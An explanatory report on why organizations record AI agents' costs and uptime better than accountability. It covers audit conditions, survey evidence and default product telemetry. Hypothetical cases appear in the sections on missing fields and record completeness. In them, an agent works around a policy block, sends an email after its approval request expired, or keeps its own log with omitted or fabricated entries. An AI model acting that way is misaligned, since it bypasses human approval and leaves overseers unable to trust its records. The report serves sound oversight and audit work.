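# Why organizations instrument AI agents for cost and uptime but not accountability

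## What does a record need before it can hold anyone to account?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions to complete a task. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent may look up a customer, call another company's service and issue a refund before anyone reads its output. Organizations that use agents collect data about them as they run, commonly to control costs and keep the service up. Another use is accountability, which means being able to establish afterwards what an agent did, whether the rules allowed it and who was responsible. A record that serves the first two purposes well can be useless for accountability.

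### Metrics, logs, traces and spans

Telemetry is the data that a running system emits about itself. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, the project behind an open standard for naming and transmitting such data, describes its common forms. A metric is a number measured over time, such as the share of requests that fail. A log is a dated entry for one event. A trace follows a single request through every component that handles it and consists of spans, which are timed steps such as a model call or a tool call. Observability is the practice of using this data to understand and repair a running system. If an agent takes forty seconds to answer, an engineer opens the trace, finds the span that took thirty-five seconds and fixes the database that caused the delay.

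Model providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word. With token counts for every run, a finance team can predict the monthly bill, charge it to the right department and catch an agent stuck in a loop before it uses up the budget overnight. Engineers watch latency (how long a response takes) and error rates. Many companies also set a service-level objective, such as 99% of requests finishing within five seconds, and an alarm that goes off when performance falls below it. The vocabulary for these measurements keeps growing. Datadog (2026), a monitoring company, lists reasoning-token tracking and the wait for the first piece of an answer among recent additions to OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI.

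Good uptime doesn't guarantee good behavior. The *Observability primer* gives the example of a shopping site that is up 100% of the time but doesn't always put the black shoes in the cart when a customer clicks on them. The problem is worse with agents, because a forbidden action can finish quickly, cheaply and without an error.

### One email, two records

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's agent that reads customer records and tries to send an email, which a policy check blocks. The agent rewrites the email, gets a person's approval and sends it. The next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have.

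Suppose an employee named Ortiz gave the agent the task and a manager named Chen approved the email. The company's Rule D-2 forbids account numbers in outgoing email, and its Rule E-4 requires a person to approve any email that draws on customer records before it leaves the company. The names, rules and numbers in this table are invented.

| Step | Cost and uptime record | Audit record |
|---|---|---|
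| Read customer records | Database call, 0.24 s, success | Query for customer 4417, the fields it returned, Ortiz as the person behind the task |
| Write first draft | 3,100 tokens, 4.2 s, success | Text of the draft |
| Try to send it | Email tool call, 0.02 s, success (the tool answered normally) | Recipient, text, and a block under rule D-2, version 7, because of an account number |
| Rewrite | 2,600 tokens, 3.9 s, success | Text of the new draft and a link to the blocked attempt |
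| Get approval | 6 min 10 s wait | Chen's approval of this recipient and this text at 14:07 |
| Send | Email tool call, 0.18 s, success | Recipient, text, time, and the mail server's own entry for the delivery |
| Whole run | 5,700 tokens, $0.04, success | Signed entries, each linked to the one before |

The middle column is accurate. An operator could use it to bill the run correctly and would have no reason to look at the run again. But it doesn't help the person who has to answer the complaint, because it lacks even the recipient's address.

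### The five conditions

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, the goal, from auditability, the system property that makes the goal reachable. They write an auditor's finding as a verdict, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c its context, ν the ruling (comply or violate), r the responsible component or chain, and σ the protection on the supporting record. Each part depends on one condition.

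*Action recoverability* is the ability to determine from a record what happened. One metric for it is the action coverage rate, the fraction of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. The email run has four such actions: the query, the blocked email, the approval and the final email. The cost record has entries for all but the approval, which appears only as a pause, so it scores 3/4. That score is high for a record that contains no recipients or text, so Nian and colleagues also measure fidelity, the share of necessary fields preserved for each recorded action.

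*Lifecycle coverage* concerns the context in which an action took place, and is measured as the fraction of execution phases that an auditor can observe. If each of the six steps in the table counts as a phase, a log with only the query and the final email scores 2/6, and an auditor reading it could not tell a clean run from one in which the agent hit a block and worked around it. The metric's inventors admit that a phase that never happened looks the same as one that nobody recorded, unless the system also marks where each phase begins and ends.

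*Policy checkability* is the fraction of policies for which someone can decide from the record whether an action complied. It covers only structural, machine-checkable rules, such as "this tool requires prior approval". The framework leaves rules that require judgment about meaning, such as "disclose nothing that could identify the customer", as an open problem. The recipient's complaint may well involve a rule of this kind.

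*Responsibility attribution* means identifying who was responsible for an action. Authority for the email passed from Ortiz to the agent to the email tool, with Chen's approval along the way. This sequence is the delegation chain. Attribution completeness is the fraction of actions for which the whole chain can be recovered. Logs often record only the last link, so they list the email tool as the sender and omit the person who set the task.

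The remaining condition is *evidence integrity*, or whether anyone should trust the record. Nian and colleagues grade it from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change the record without detection, so someone could insert Chen's approval the morning after the complaint. Level 1 is append-only storage, which prevents deletion and reordering. Level 2 is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the later links. Level 3 adds digital signatures that an outsider can verify. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has identified audit-trail integrity as a gap and called for logs that resist tampering by the agents.

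Nian and colleagues argue that each of these five can fail while the others hold, and that other candidates either reduce to one of the five or, like privacy, limit how an organization may collect evidence. They don't formally prove that the list is complete. Other lists overlap with theirs but differ in what they require. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for instance, recommends that developers also log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected, whereas Nian and colleagues want a record of its externally visible actions.

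### What one missing field does

Suppose the company's software had stored every entry in the right-hand column except who approved the email and when. Did the agent comply with rule E-4?

Nobody can decide, and Proposition 1 in *Auditable Agents* explains why. Each policy needs a set of fields. For E-4 these are the source of the email's content, its destination, the time of sending, the approver and the time of approval. A ruling is possible only if the entries for all the steps in the run that could supply any of these fields together contain every one of them. If even one field is missing from all those entries, the policy's value is "undecidable", a third outcome beside "comply" and "violate".

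The proof takes one short paragraph because the result follows almost directly from the definition of "decidable", and Nian and colleagues concede that it isn't deep. The result is useful because it doesn't depend on the number of entries. The company could log ten million more events about tokens, timings and retries, and E-4 would stay undecidable as long as none of them included the approver.

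*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, has an argument that makes this clearer. Suppose the email had one of two histories. In one, Chen approved it at 14:07. In the other, the approval request expired after six minutes and the agent sent the email anyway. Without the approval field, both histories leave the same record, including the pause. Any method of reading the record must therefore return the same answer for both, and either "comply" or "violate" would be wrong for one of them.

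A missing approval is therefore not evidence of a violation. In one of Zhao's constructed cases, a firm loses an hour of its authorization server's log during a storage migration, and an email from that hour has no approval in any surviving record. Zhao argues that reporting a violation would be a mistake, though the lost log is itself a failing. The firm can still check one of its two policies, rule D-2, because the text of the email survives. But unless the approval left a trace in another system, no later analysis can recover it. Signing the record after the complaint wouldn't help either, because a signature protects entries only from the moment of signing.

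### Who writes the record, and whether it is complete

Zhao also considers a case in which the record has an approval field, but the agent's own software filled it in. A firm claims that a person approves every external email, and the agent's chat interface has logged a confirmation for one email under an employee's account. But the authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, has no record of a permission covering that email. If the server's log is complete, the firm's claim is false.

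Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) took the same view in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. One of its working groups has since adopted the draft. Under the IETF (2026) text, a click in an agent's interface does not count as authorization until it is bound to a permission from the authorization server. The draft also lists seven minimum items for audit logs, including the agent's identity, the person or system it acts for, the tool, the requested action and the decision on it. Zhao points out that this minimum omits the details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. By Proposition 1, a company that logged only the minimum could not check a rule about who may receive its emails.

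It is harder to show that a record is complete than to show that it hasn't been altered. Zhao describes a signed, hash-chained agent log that passes every check and lists three emails, while the mail gateway shows four. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain over an agent's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software flagged them all. Entries can also disappear without any dishonesty. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) crashed a database set to confirm entries before writing them to disk. Over five runs, it lost seven decisions already sent to clients. The chains still passed verification because losing the newest entries leaves the links between the remaining ones intact.

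A claim such as "a person approves every email" is easier to disprove than to support. A single unapproved email disproves it, but an auditor who wants to support it needs evidence that no email is missing from the record. The agent's own log cannot supply that evidence.

### Sampling and retention

Operators of large systems deliberately discard most of their traces, which is the right choice for debugging. According to Datadog, large clusters produce more than 10 billion spans a day, most of them from healthy requests that nobody will ever investigate. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* says that in high-volume systems, a sample of 1% or less can often represent the rest very accurately. Head sampling selects traces at the start of a request, typically at random, while tail sampling waits until a trace is finished and can then keep the ones with errors or long delays.

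An engineer looking for a slow database can use any of thousands of typical slow requests, but an auditor needs the trace of one particular email. If the system keeps a random 1% of traces, there is a one in a hundred chance that it kept that one. Sampling also gives weak support to general claims. If an agent sends 2,000 emails a month and 20 of the traces survive, all showing an approval, that result is still statistically compatible with about 14% of the emails, or some 280, having gone out unapproved. Financial auditors also work from samples, but they draw them from complete books and can go back to check any other entry.

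Tail sampling can be worse than random sampling. No step shows an error in the table's cost and uptime column, so a sampler that keeps runs with errors would discard this one. A sampler that keeps slow runs might keep it because of the six-minute wait for Chen, but it would discard a run in which the agent skipped the approval and sent the email immediately, because that run would be fast.

Datadog notes that software can compute the totals for requests, errors and latency before sampling, so the operator's dashboards still cover all traffic. A company can therefore have exact figures on how its agents perform but no evidence of most of what they did.

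Like sampling, a short retention period (the time a record is kept before deletion) can leave no record of the event in question. Thirty days may be plenty for an engineer, who has little use for a trace once the bug is fixed, but a customer may complain in week nine, after the trace has been deleted. Storing every span instead of a sample can also force a shorter retention period when space or money is limited. OpenTelemetry lists rules that prohibit dropping data among the reasons not to sample.

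### What it costs in time

Checking and recording every action can add little delay to an agent's work, according to measurements Nian and colleagues report from Aegis, a program built by members of the same group. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, scans it, applies the company's policies, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. Across 1,000 consecutive interceptions, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay is under 1% of even a one-second response.

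The evidence is narrow, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge. All their results come from tools they built, and they studied only open-source systems, although accountability arguably matters most in commercial ones. They never carried out a full audit that measured all five conditions on one deployed system and reached a verdict. Aegis meets four of the conditions. For the fifth, responsibility, it records the immediate executor and the session but not the full chain behind them.

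*Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), which comes from outside the group, also suggests that recording adds little delay. It reports a median of about 6 milliseconds to write each audit entry to a database, in agent runs that lasted about a minute, though it measured only 20 entries. Shaw tested what happens to the record when parts of the system fail. The system in that study doesn't answer a request until the decision is saved to disk. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of deliberate fault and 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client had a record.

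Shaw found that this record-keeping limits volume, because each customer's chain accepts only one entry at a time. A single customer could sustain a median of about 58 decisions per second before delays grew too long. The test ran on one laptop, so the number will not carry over to a data center, but the bottleneck might. Because of the faults, thousands of recorded decisions also reached the client too late or not at all. An entry that reads "allowed" therefore doesn't prove that the email went out, which is why the table includes the mail server's own entry.

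Given these figures, delay is a weak excuse for not keeping an audit record, though volume could be a valid one for a company whose agents make hundreds of calls a second.

### Is observability enough?

A skeptic could accept all of this and still doubt that organizations need a second kind of record. Tracing tools for agents already capture prompts, tool calls and the order of steps, and engineers can attach any attribute to a span, including an approver's name. On this view, the company in the example configured its tracing incompletely and can fix the problem by adding a field.

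Nian and colleagues argue that a dashboard can record every prompt and tool name yet omit approvals, caller identities and categories of data, and lack any protection against editing. Observability, they say, lets an operator know that something happened, while an audit has to determine what happened, whether it complied and who was responsible. In their comparison of existing work, the observability entry covers neither responsibility nor integrity.

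Other papers reach the same conclusion from different starting points. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, observe that an ordinary log typically records "payment executed" without linking it to anyone's intent or approval. They add that an agent's records of itself can be useful telemetry but cannot, on their own, give an outsider proof. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, argue that debugging logs do not establish who wrote an entry, in what order entries were written, or whether any are missing. They cite a benchmark that tested methods for assigning blame from the logs of multi-agent systems. The best methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Du and Chen are presenting a rival system, but the benchmark was developed by others.

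The skeptic is right that a trace can carry an approval. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for an IETF session on common audit records, Kühlewind (2026) named OpenTelemetry as a possible way to carry them. The IETF declined the request in July 2026. Besides adding a field for the approval, the company would have to exempt the record from sampling, keep it for longer, protect it from editing and have some system other than the agent write part of it. The result would be an audit record, even if it was built with tracing tools.

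So the dispute is mostly about what existing tools do, and *Auditable Agents* offers little evidence on that. Its observability entry rests on a single paper, a 2024 survey of 17 tools by Dong and colleagues. Nian and colleagues graded what that survey describes and did not test the products that organizations run today.

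## Do organizations really track what agents cost better than what agents do?

Surveys suggest that organizations track what agents cost better than what agents do, but the gap is less than ten points when the questions are similarly strict. Two results from February 2026 show a much larger gap. Among teams that manage technology spending, 98% reported managing AI spending, while only 28% of IT and security professionals said their organization could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or a system in every environment. Most of that 70-point difference comes from who answered and how strict each question was. The remaining difference is that a company receives some record of its costs even if it does nothing, but may have no record of an agent's actions.

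### What the 98% measures

FinOps is the practice, and often the team, that tracks and manages spending on cloud services and AI. Its trade association, the FinOps Foundation, surveys practitioners every year. *State of FinOps Survey* (2026), a release from the association's parent body, the Linux Foundation, reports that 98% of 1,192 respondents manage AI spending, up from 63% in 2025 and 31% in 2024.

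Slides on the same survey from the FinOps Foundation (2026) show that the question covered spending that the team manages "today and in the next 12 months". A team that doesn't manage AI spending yet but expects to within a year therefore counts toward the 98%. This may explain part of the rise from 63% in 2025. The FinOps Foundation's *State Of FinOps* report for 2025 describes the 63% as teams already managing AI spending, and nearly all practitioners in that report expected to deal with it within a year. If the 2025 figure had included those plans, it might already have been close to 98%. The slides also give the sample size as 966 after the Foundation removed duplicates and cleaned the data.

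The choice of respondents matters more than the wording. They manage technology spending for a living, so the survey misses organizations where nobody watches the AI bill. The result shows that AI became a normal part of cost teams' work within two years, but it can't show how many organizations have such a team.

Organizations can also manage AI spending without knowing it in detail. When the FinOps Foundation asked practitioners what their tools lacked, they most often wanted monitoring of AI spending down to the level of tokens, model requests and chip use. AI cost management was also the skill teams most often wanted to add, at 58%.

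### Tracking costs and controlling them

In July 2026, McKinsey's *The cost of intelligence* reported that 93% of survey respondents had exceeded their AI budgets. The sample was small, with 75 people in five industries according to MarketScale's *60% of agentic AI costs go to response refinement*, so 93% is about 70 people. McKinsey also sells advice on controlling AI costs.

Even at face value, the figure shows poor control and forecasting, not poor tracking. Respondents can report going over budget only if they have compared a budget with a bill. McKinsey notes that the number of tokens an agent needs for the same task can vary up to 30-fold, so a company could record every token and still be unable to predict next month's bill.

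On tracking itself, McKinsey estimates that only 20–25% of companies have mature FinOps practices for AI, and that 20–30% of AI spending often goes unaccounted for because business units buy tools on their own. The second estimate comes from McKinsey's consulting experience, not from the survey.

KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) has a far larger sample, of 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries and territories. Only 35% called the operating costs of their AI systems fully visible and actively monitored, while 42% called them somewhat visible, 13% saw them only after billing, and 8% found them largely invisible. Full visibility was even less common at large American companies. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) covers 204 leaders at firms with revenue of at least $1 billion. Of these firms, 26% had full, real-time visibility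 of operating costs and 66% had monitoring dashboards, so at least 40% had a dashboard without full visibility.

About a third of leaders answer yes to the strict version of the cost question, a share much closer to the 28% on tracing than the FinOps result is.

### What security professionals report

The 28% comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes good security practice in cloud computing. Between February and April 2026, it published three online surveys of IT and security professionals on AI agents. In each case, a company that sells identity or security products for agents paid for the project and helped write the questions, while the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

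Strata Identity sponsored the tracing survey, which drew 285 responses in September and October 2025. The survey's standard of "all environments" is strict, so an organization that can trace every agent in its cloud systems but none in one old internal application doesn't meet it. The survey also found that 21% kept a real-time registry of their agents and that 84% doubted they could pass a compliance audit of agent behavior or access.

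Aembit, another identity company, sponsored a survey that drew 228 responses in January 2026. Its best-known result is that 68% of organizations cannot clearly tell an agent's actions from a human's. In the full report (Baron, 2026), 32% could distinguish the two "very clearly", and the 68% is everyone else, including anyone who chose a milder form of yes. The press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), omits the word "very". It also claims that 85% of organizations use agents in production, which is hard to reconcile with the 18% of respondents who reported using no agents.

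Baron also reports that 69% of the same 228 people agreed they could trace an agent's actions back to the underlying context or initiator, 25% of them strongly. Either side could therefore cite the survey.

The answers about how agents log in are more useful because they describe actual arrangements rather than respondents' confidence. Respondents could choose several answers, and 43% reported that agents use shared or generic service accounts, logins that belong to no particular person or program. Another 31% let agents act under a human user's identity. If five agents share one account, the system they log in to records the same name for all five. In the email example, the mail server would record the delivery accurately, but nothing in that record would link it to Ortiz. The company might still find the link in the agent software's own traces, which could be why so many respondents believe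 they can trace actions.

Even this finding depends on how the question is worded. In *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, Mascellino (2026) describes a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) for Cequence Security. Only 3% said that their agents shared or inherited credentials from user or service accounts. EMA seems to have asked about policy, since 54.5% answered that they required unique identities and enforced the rule, and 32.2% that they required them without consistent enforcement. A company with a rule and several agents that break it could be counted in the 32.2% in EMA's survey and the 43% in the other.

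On the EMA question closest to audit records, just over 46% of the leaders said they had no easy way to compile a full record of what a particular agent had done in the past 30 days. At most 54% thought they had one, and that figure reflects their own judgment, not a test. Thirty days is also a modest requirement, since complaints can arrive later than that.

### Confident, and surprised by unknown agents

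The third survey from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), sponsored by Token Security, collected 418 responses in January 2026. In it, 68% of respondents expressed high confidence in their visibility into agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. At least half of all respondents must therefore be in both groups. (The 68% confidence figure is unrelated to the 68% in Aembit's survey.)

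The Alliance treats this as a contradiction, and for many organizations it probably is. But a company that looks for unregistered agents will find some, and one that finds none because it never looks may feel just as confident. According to the release's headline, 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but respondents were reporting agents they had already found. The stronger evidence of a problem is that 41% found unknown agents more than once, which suggests that new agents were appearing faster than anyone registered them.

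Sponsorship doesn't make these results false, but it gives the sponsor a reason to prefer strict questions and publicists a reason to lead with the worst answer. The FinOps Foundation has the opposite interest, because a result of 98% makes its discipline look indispensable. Comparing its number with the Alliance's combines two biases that both widen the difference.

### Agent builders give a different picture

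Developers report much better visibility into their agents. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* collected 1,340 responses in November and December 2025. Of the respondents, 89% said their organizations had some form of observability for agents, and 62% said they had tracing detailed enough to inspect individual steps and tool calls. Among those with agents in production, the figures were 94% and 71.5%.

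That last number is twice the share of leaders in KPMG's survey who have full visibility of their AI costs. Judging only by these two surveys, organizations seem to know more about what their agents do than about what the agents cost.

LangChain sells a tracing product, so it too has an interest in the result. Its respondents also differ from the Alliance's, since nearly half worked at companies with fewer than 100 people and 63% worked in technology. An engineer at a small software company can answer for the one agent the team built, while a security manager at a bank has to answer for agents that other departments bought and agents the bank hasn't discovered yet.

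Both could be right about their own organizations. But LangChain's results show only whether a team can inspect an agent's steps, not whether its traces would meet the five conditions for accountability.

### Comparing questions of similar strictness

A fairer comparison sets easy questions about cost beside easy questions about actions, and hard ones beside hard ones.

| Strictness of the question | Cost | Agents' actions |
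|---|---|---|
| Does the organization do this at all? | 98% manage AI spending or plan to within a year (FinOps Foundation) | 89% have some observability for agents (LangChain) |
| Can it do this at least in part? | 77% call costs fully or somewhat visible (KPMG) | 69% agree, at least somewhat, that they can trace an action to its context or initiator (Baron) |
| Can it do this fully? | 35% call costs fully visible and actively monitored (KPMG) | 28% can reliably trace actions in all environments (Cloud Security Alliance) |

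Cost tracking is ahead in every row by seven to nine points, but that gap is too small to support a strong conclusion. Which questions to pair is a matter of judgment, and different people answered each one. The 285 respondents behind the 28% aren't a random sample, and even if they were, the margin of error would be about five points either way.

KPMG comes closest to avoiding this problem, because it asked the same leaders about both subjects. They rated how clear and well managed four things were at their organization: the ongoing operating cost of AI, who is accountable for the quality of AI data, where humans should review or override AI outputs, and how easily staff can pause AI-driven decisions. For each of the four, 34% or 35% answered "very clear".

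Leaders say they are equally unsure of both costs and accountability, which counts against the idea that they have mastered the first and neglected the second. But none of the four questions were about records. A company with a firm rule that Chen must approve certain emails could truthfully answer "very clear" on human review, even if its software never stored an approval.

### What academic researchers found

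Two academic studies avoid the sponsors' incentives, though neither measures exactly what the surveys do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agent products as they stood at the end of 2025. Ten provided detailed traces of the agent's actions along with its visible reasoning. Six showed a summary of the reasoning but no detailed traces of tool use. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. For many of the business products, public information didn't show whether customers could monitor individual runs.

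These results support half of the premise, since detailed records of actions are far from universal, even among leading products. But the Index doesn't show that cost is better covered, because a product with no usage monitoring is also a poor source of cost data. Staufer and colleagues read public documents and tried demos where they could, but didn't test how the agents behaved. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Some products may record more than their documentation shows.

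The Index also offers independent evidence that some agents are hard to tell from humans. Six of the 30 products identify themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would and connect from home or local internet addresses, so they look like human visitors in the website's log. Only one product, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically so that the website can verify where they came from.

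The other study, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), interviewed 20 teams and analyzed survey responses about 86 agents in pilot or full use. When the surveyed developers ranked five kinds of challenge by difficulty, 38% put core technical performance first, a category that includes reliability, speed and the ability to handle growth. Another 17% put compliance and user trust first, and 3% chose transparency and governance, which includes deciding who is liable for an agent's decisions.

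This result gives limited support to the claim that organizations care about uptime and not accountability. The same people ranked both, which makes the comparison more direct, but only 29 of them answered, so the 38% is eleven people and the 3% is one. The categories also make the result harder to interpret, because Pan and colleagues placed tracking versions "for auditability" under data and model integrity, not governance. They caution that a low rank means a challenge is a lower priority than the others, not that it is solved or unimportant.

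The interviews cast some doubt on the premise that organizations closely track what agents cost. Teams told the researchers that the price of running a model was negligible next to the pay of the medical professionals or senior engineers whose time it saved, so they chose the most capable models available. Their main concern was reliability. Their agents also worked under close supervision, with 68% taking at most ten steps before a person stepped in. A team whose staff check the output as it appears may see little need to record it, but an unrecorded check doesn't help when someone complains later.

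### The bill arrives anyway

The surveys compare how well organizations think they are doing. *The Audit Trail That Doesn't Exist*, a September 2026 article from the market research firm IDC, instead compares what records exist. It describes token costs as a visibility problem in which the numbers exist but nobody governs them. It argues that agents' actions often leave no record at all, because agents can act and delegate without a person creating the paper trail that compliance normally depends on.

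IDC's article reports that 60% of security leaders lack basic means of containing an agent and 35% cannot shut down a rogue one. It doesn't measure how often records are missing, so its argument depends on its reasoning. IDC's director of content marketing wrote the article, which ends by promoting an IDC product.

The reasoning is sound on the main point. A provider that charges by the token has to count tokens and bill for them, so the customer gets a cost record without configuring anything. Even the 13% of leaders in KPMG's survey who see their costs only after billing do eventually see them. An unregistered agent still adds to somebody's bill. But no supplier sends a monthly statement of which customers an agent emailed and who approved each message.

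Organizations can also reconstruct costs after the fact more easily than approvals, because they cannot recover an approval that no system stored. McKinsey describes an organization that set out to consolidate its AI spending and found that the cost information already existed, scattered across assistants, model contracts, software features, experiments and purchases by individual business units.

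Organizations get some cost data without doing anything to create it, while much of what an audit needs exists only if someone decided beforehand to record it. That cost data can be limited, since an invoice total doesn't show which agent spent the money and a flat fee per user hides consumption altogether. And some agent actions do leave a record elsewhere, as the email did in the mail server's log. The surveys don't establish that organizations do much better on cost beyond the data they start with.

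### How far to trust each claim

| Claim | Source | Sponsor or publisher's interest | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% manage AI spending | Linux Foundation; FinOps Foundation | Trade association for cost managers | Good for cost teams, weak for organizations in general; includes plans |
| 93% exceeded their AI budgets | McKinsey | Sells advice on AI costs | Weak: about 75 respondents, and concerns control more than tracking |
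| 35% have full visibility of AI costs; leaders are no clearer on costs than on oversight | KPMG | Sells advice on both | Moderate: large sample and the same respondents, but no question on records of actions |
| 28% can reliably trace agents' actions everywhere | Cloud Security Alliance | Strata Identity, which sells identity software for agents | Moderate to weak: 285 responses and a very strict question |
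| 68% cannot clearly tell agents from humans | Baron | Aembit, which sells access controls for agents | Weak: the question said "very clearly", and 69% agreed they could trace actions |
| 43% use shared service accounts for agents | Baron | Aembit | Moderate: concerns an arrangement and not confidence, but a rival survey found 3% with other wording |
| 68% are confident in their visibility, yet 82% found unknown agents | Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security, which sells tools for finding agents | Moderate for the discoveries, weaker as proof of false confidence |
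| 46% could not easily produce a 30-day audit trail for one agent | Mascellino | Cequence Security, which paid for the survey | Moderate: the most relevant question, but 202 self-assessments |
| 62% have detailed tracing, or 71.5% of those in production | LangChain | Sells tracing software | Moderate for agent builders; doesn't establish that traces would serve as audit records |
| 10 of 30 agent products provide detailed action traces | Staufer and colleagues | Academic researchers | Good for public documentation; doesn't measure what customers record |
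| 3% rank governance as the top challenge | Pan and colleagues | Academic and industry researchers, with gifts from technology companies and others | Weak: one person out of 29 |
| Cost numbers exist, while records of actions often don't | IDC | Sells market research | Sound reasoning, but no measurement of missing records |

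## What do agent products record unless someone changes the settings?

Every model response includes token counts, but getting a usable record of an agent's actions usually requires someone to turn on an export, choose to include the text the agent read and wrote, and sometimes buy a more expensive plan. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, turns on its office agent, Cowork, by default for most business customers, but the service that lets a company retrieve full transcripts of Cowork sessions stays off until the account's main owner enables it.

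### Token counts are a by-product of billing

When the agent in the email example wrote its first draft, it sent a model instructions and a customer's details and got text back. The provider had to count the tokens for billing, and it returned the count of 3,100 with the text. Software that tracks spending only had to copy that number. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, likewise takes its token counts from the usage figures in each response, and it adds an estimated cost in dollars.

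The provider needs an account to charge, which a whole department can share. It doesn't need to know who asked an agent to send an email or who approved it. If a developer signs in to Claude Code with a Claude account, the data it exports includes token counts and the developer's email address. If the company connects with an API key (a password for programs) or through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, the data still includes token counts, but the only identifiers are for the installation and the session, so the company has to add names itself.

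Cost data can be hard to compare across products. Claude Code's input token count leaves out text that the model reads from a cache of recently processed material, while OpenTelemetry's count includes it. A request with 200 new tokens and 2,900 cached ones would count as 200 under the first method and 3,100 under the second, so a company that adds up figures from several products can get a meaningless total. Anthropic also says its dollar amounts are approximate and refers customers to the provider's bill for the official number.

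### What the common standard asks software to record

OpenTelemetry publishes conventions that name the fields AI software should record, so that monitoring products from different companies can read the same data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers a single call to a model, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for creating and running an agent. Each field has a requirement level, and in April 2026 the main fields had the following levels.

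| Requirement level | What software should do | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Always record it | Type of operation, AI provider |
| Conditionally required | Record it if it applies or is available | Type of error, model requested, conversation ID, and the agent's name, ID and version |
| Recommended | Record it by default where practical | Input and output token counts, model settings, reason the model stopped |
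| Opt-in | Record it only if the user asks | Text of messages to and from the model, its standing instructions, definitions of its tools |

The standard doesn't require anyone to record costs. But it recommends that software include token counts by default, and the model's response makes them easy to include.

None of the fields for calling a model or running an agent identifies the person who authorized the action. The agent's ID would show which agent wrote the email, but the record wouldn't name Ortiz or Chen. The conversation ID helps only if the company separately records who started each conversation. Developers can add a field for the approver, but each company would choose its own name for it, and an off-the-shelf monitoring product wouldn't be set up to read it.

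The conventions are also unfinished. In April 2026 OpenTelemetry still labeled both documents "Development". Only a few general fields, such as error type and server address, were labeled "Stable". Software built on version 1.36.0 or earlier should keep producing the old fields unless the user opts in to the new ones, so two products can follow OpenTelemetry's conventions and still record different things.

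### Privacy explains the missing text but not the missing approver

OpenTelemetry has a good reason to make message text opt-in. It warns that these fields are "likely to contain sensitive information including user/PII data" (PII is personally identifiable information). In the email example, recording the text would copy customer 4417's details into a monitoring system, where engineers with no reason to open that customer's file could read them. Data protection law may restrict such copies. OpenTelemetry also advises against recording tool definitions by default, because they can be large.

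Neither reason explains why the approver's name isn't recorded. An entry like "Chen, 14:07" takes up a few bytes and reveals little that the company's email system doesn't already hold. Claude Code includes a signed-in developer's email address in its exports without any special setting, so at least one major AI company considers an employee's identity acceptable in telemetry.

A likelier explanation is that the conventions describe calls to models and agents, while approval happens elsewhere, often in another program. A company that keeps all message text out of its monitoring could still record every field that rule E-4 on approval requires, but it couldn't check rule D-2 on account numbers.

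### What Claude Code exports

Claude Code sends nothing to a company's monitoring system until someone configures an export. The administrator can choose to export metrics, events or both. In October 2026 the eight metrics covered sessions, lines of code, proposed code changes, saved code changes, tokens, estimated cost, active time, and whether developers accepted or rejected edits. With metrics alone, a company can break down its costs by model and by outside tool, but it can't look up an individual action.

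Events, which record individual steps, contain much more. Suppose Ortiz had run the email task in Claude Code, with the company's mail system connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for linking agents to tools and data sources. If someone complained, the company could use the events to answer some of the questions that followed.

| Question | Events with default settings | What it takes to learn more |
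|---|---|---|
| What did the run cost? | Tokens and estimated cost for each model request | Nothing |
| Who ran the session? | Ortiz's email address, if signed in with a Claude account | With API keys or a cloud service, the company must add names itself |
| What did Ortiz ask for? | The length of the request | A setting for prompt text |
| Did anyone allow the email? | Accepted or rejected, and whether a person or a setting decided | If a setting decided, the event doesn't show which one |
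| Which tool did the agent use? | The placeholder "mcp_tool" | A setting for tool details |
| Who received the email? | The size of the tool's input in bytes | The same setting for tool details |
| What did the email contain? | The size of the tool's input in bytes | Tool details for a short email, and a further setting for a long one |

By default, the events record permission decisions as well as costs, and Anthropic calls such events "the audit data source for Claude Code activity". But the decision recorded is that of whoever is at the keyboard, so the events would show Ortiz but not Chen, who approves in a separate application. If Ortiz had once told Claude Code not to ask again about the email tool, later emails would be recorded as allowed by configuration, and an auditor couldn't tell from the event whether Ortiz's choice or an administrator's rule had allowed them.

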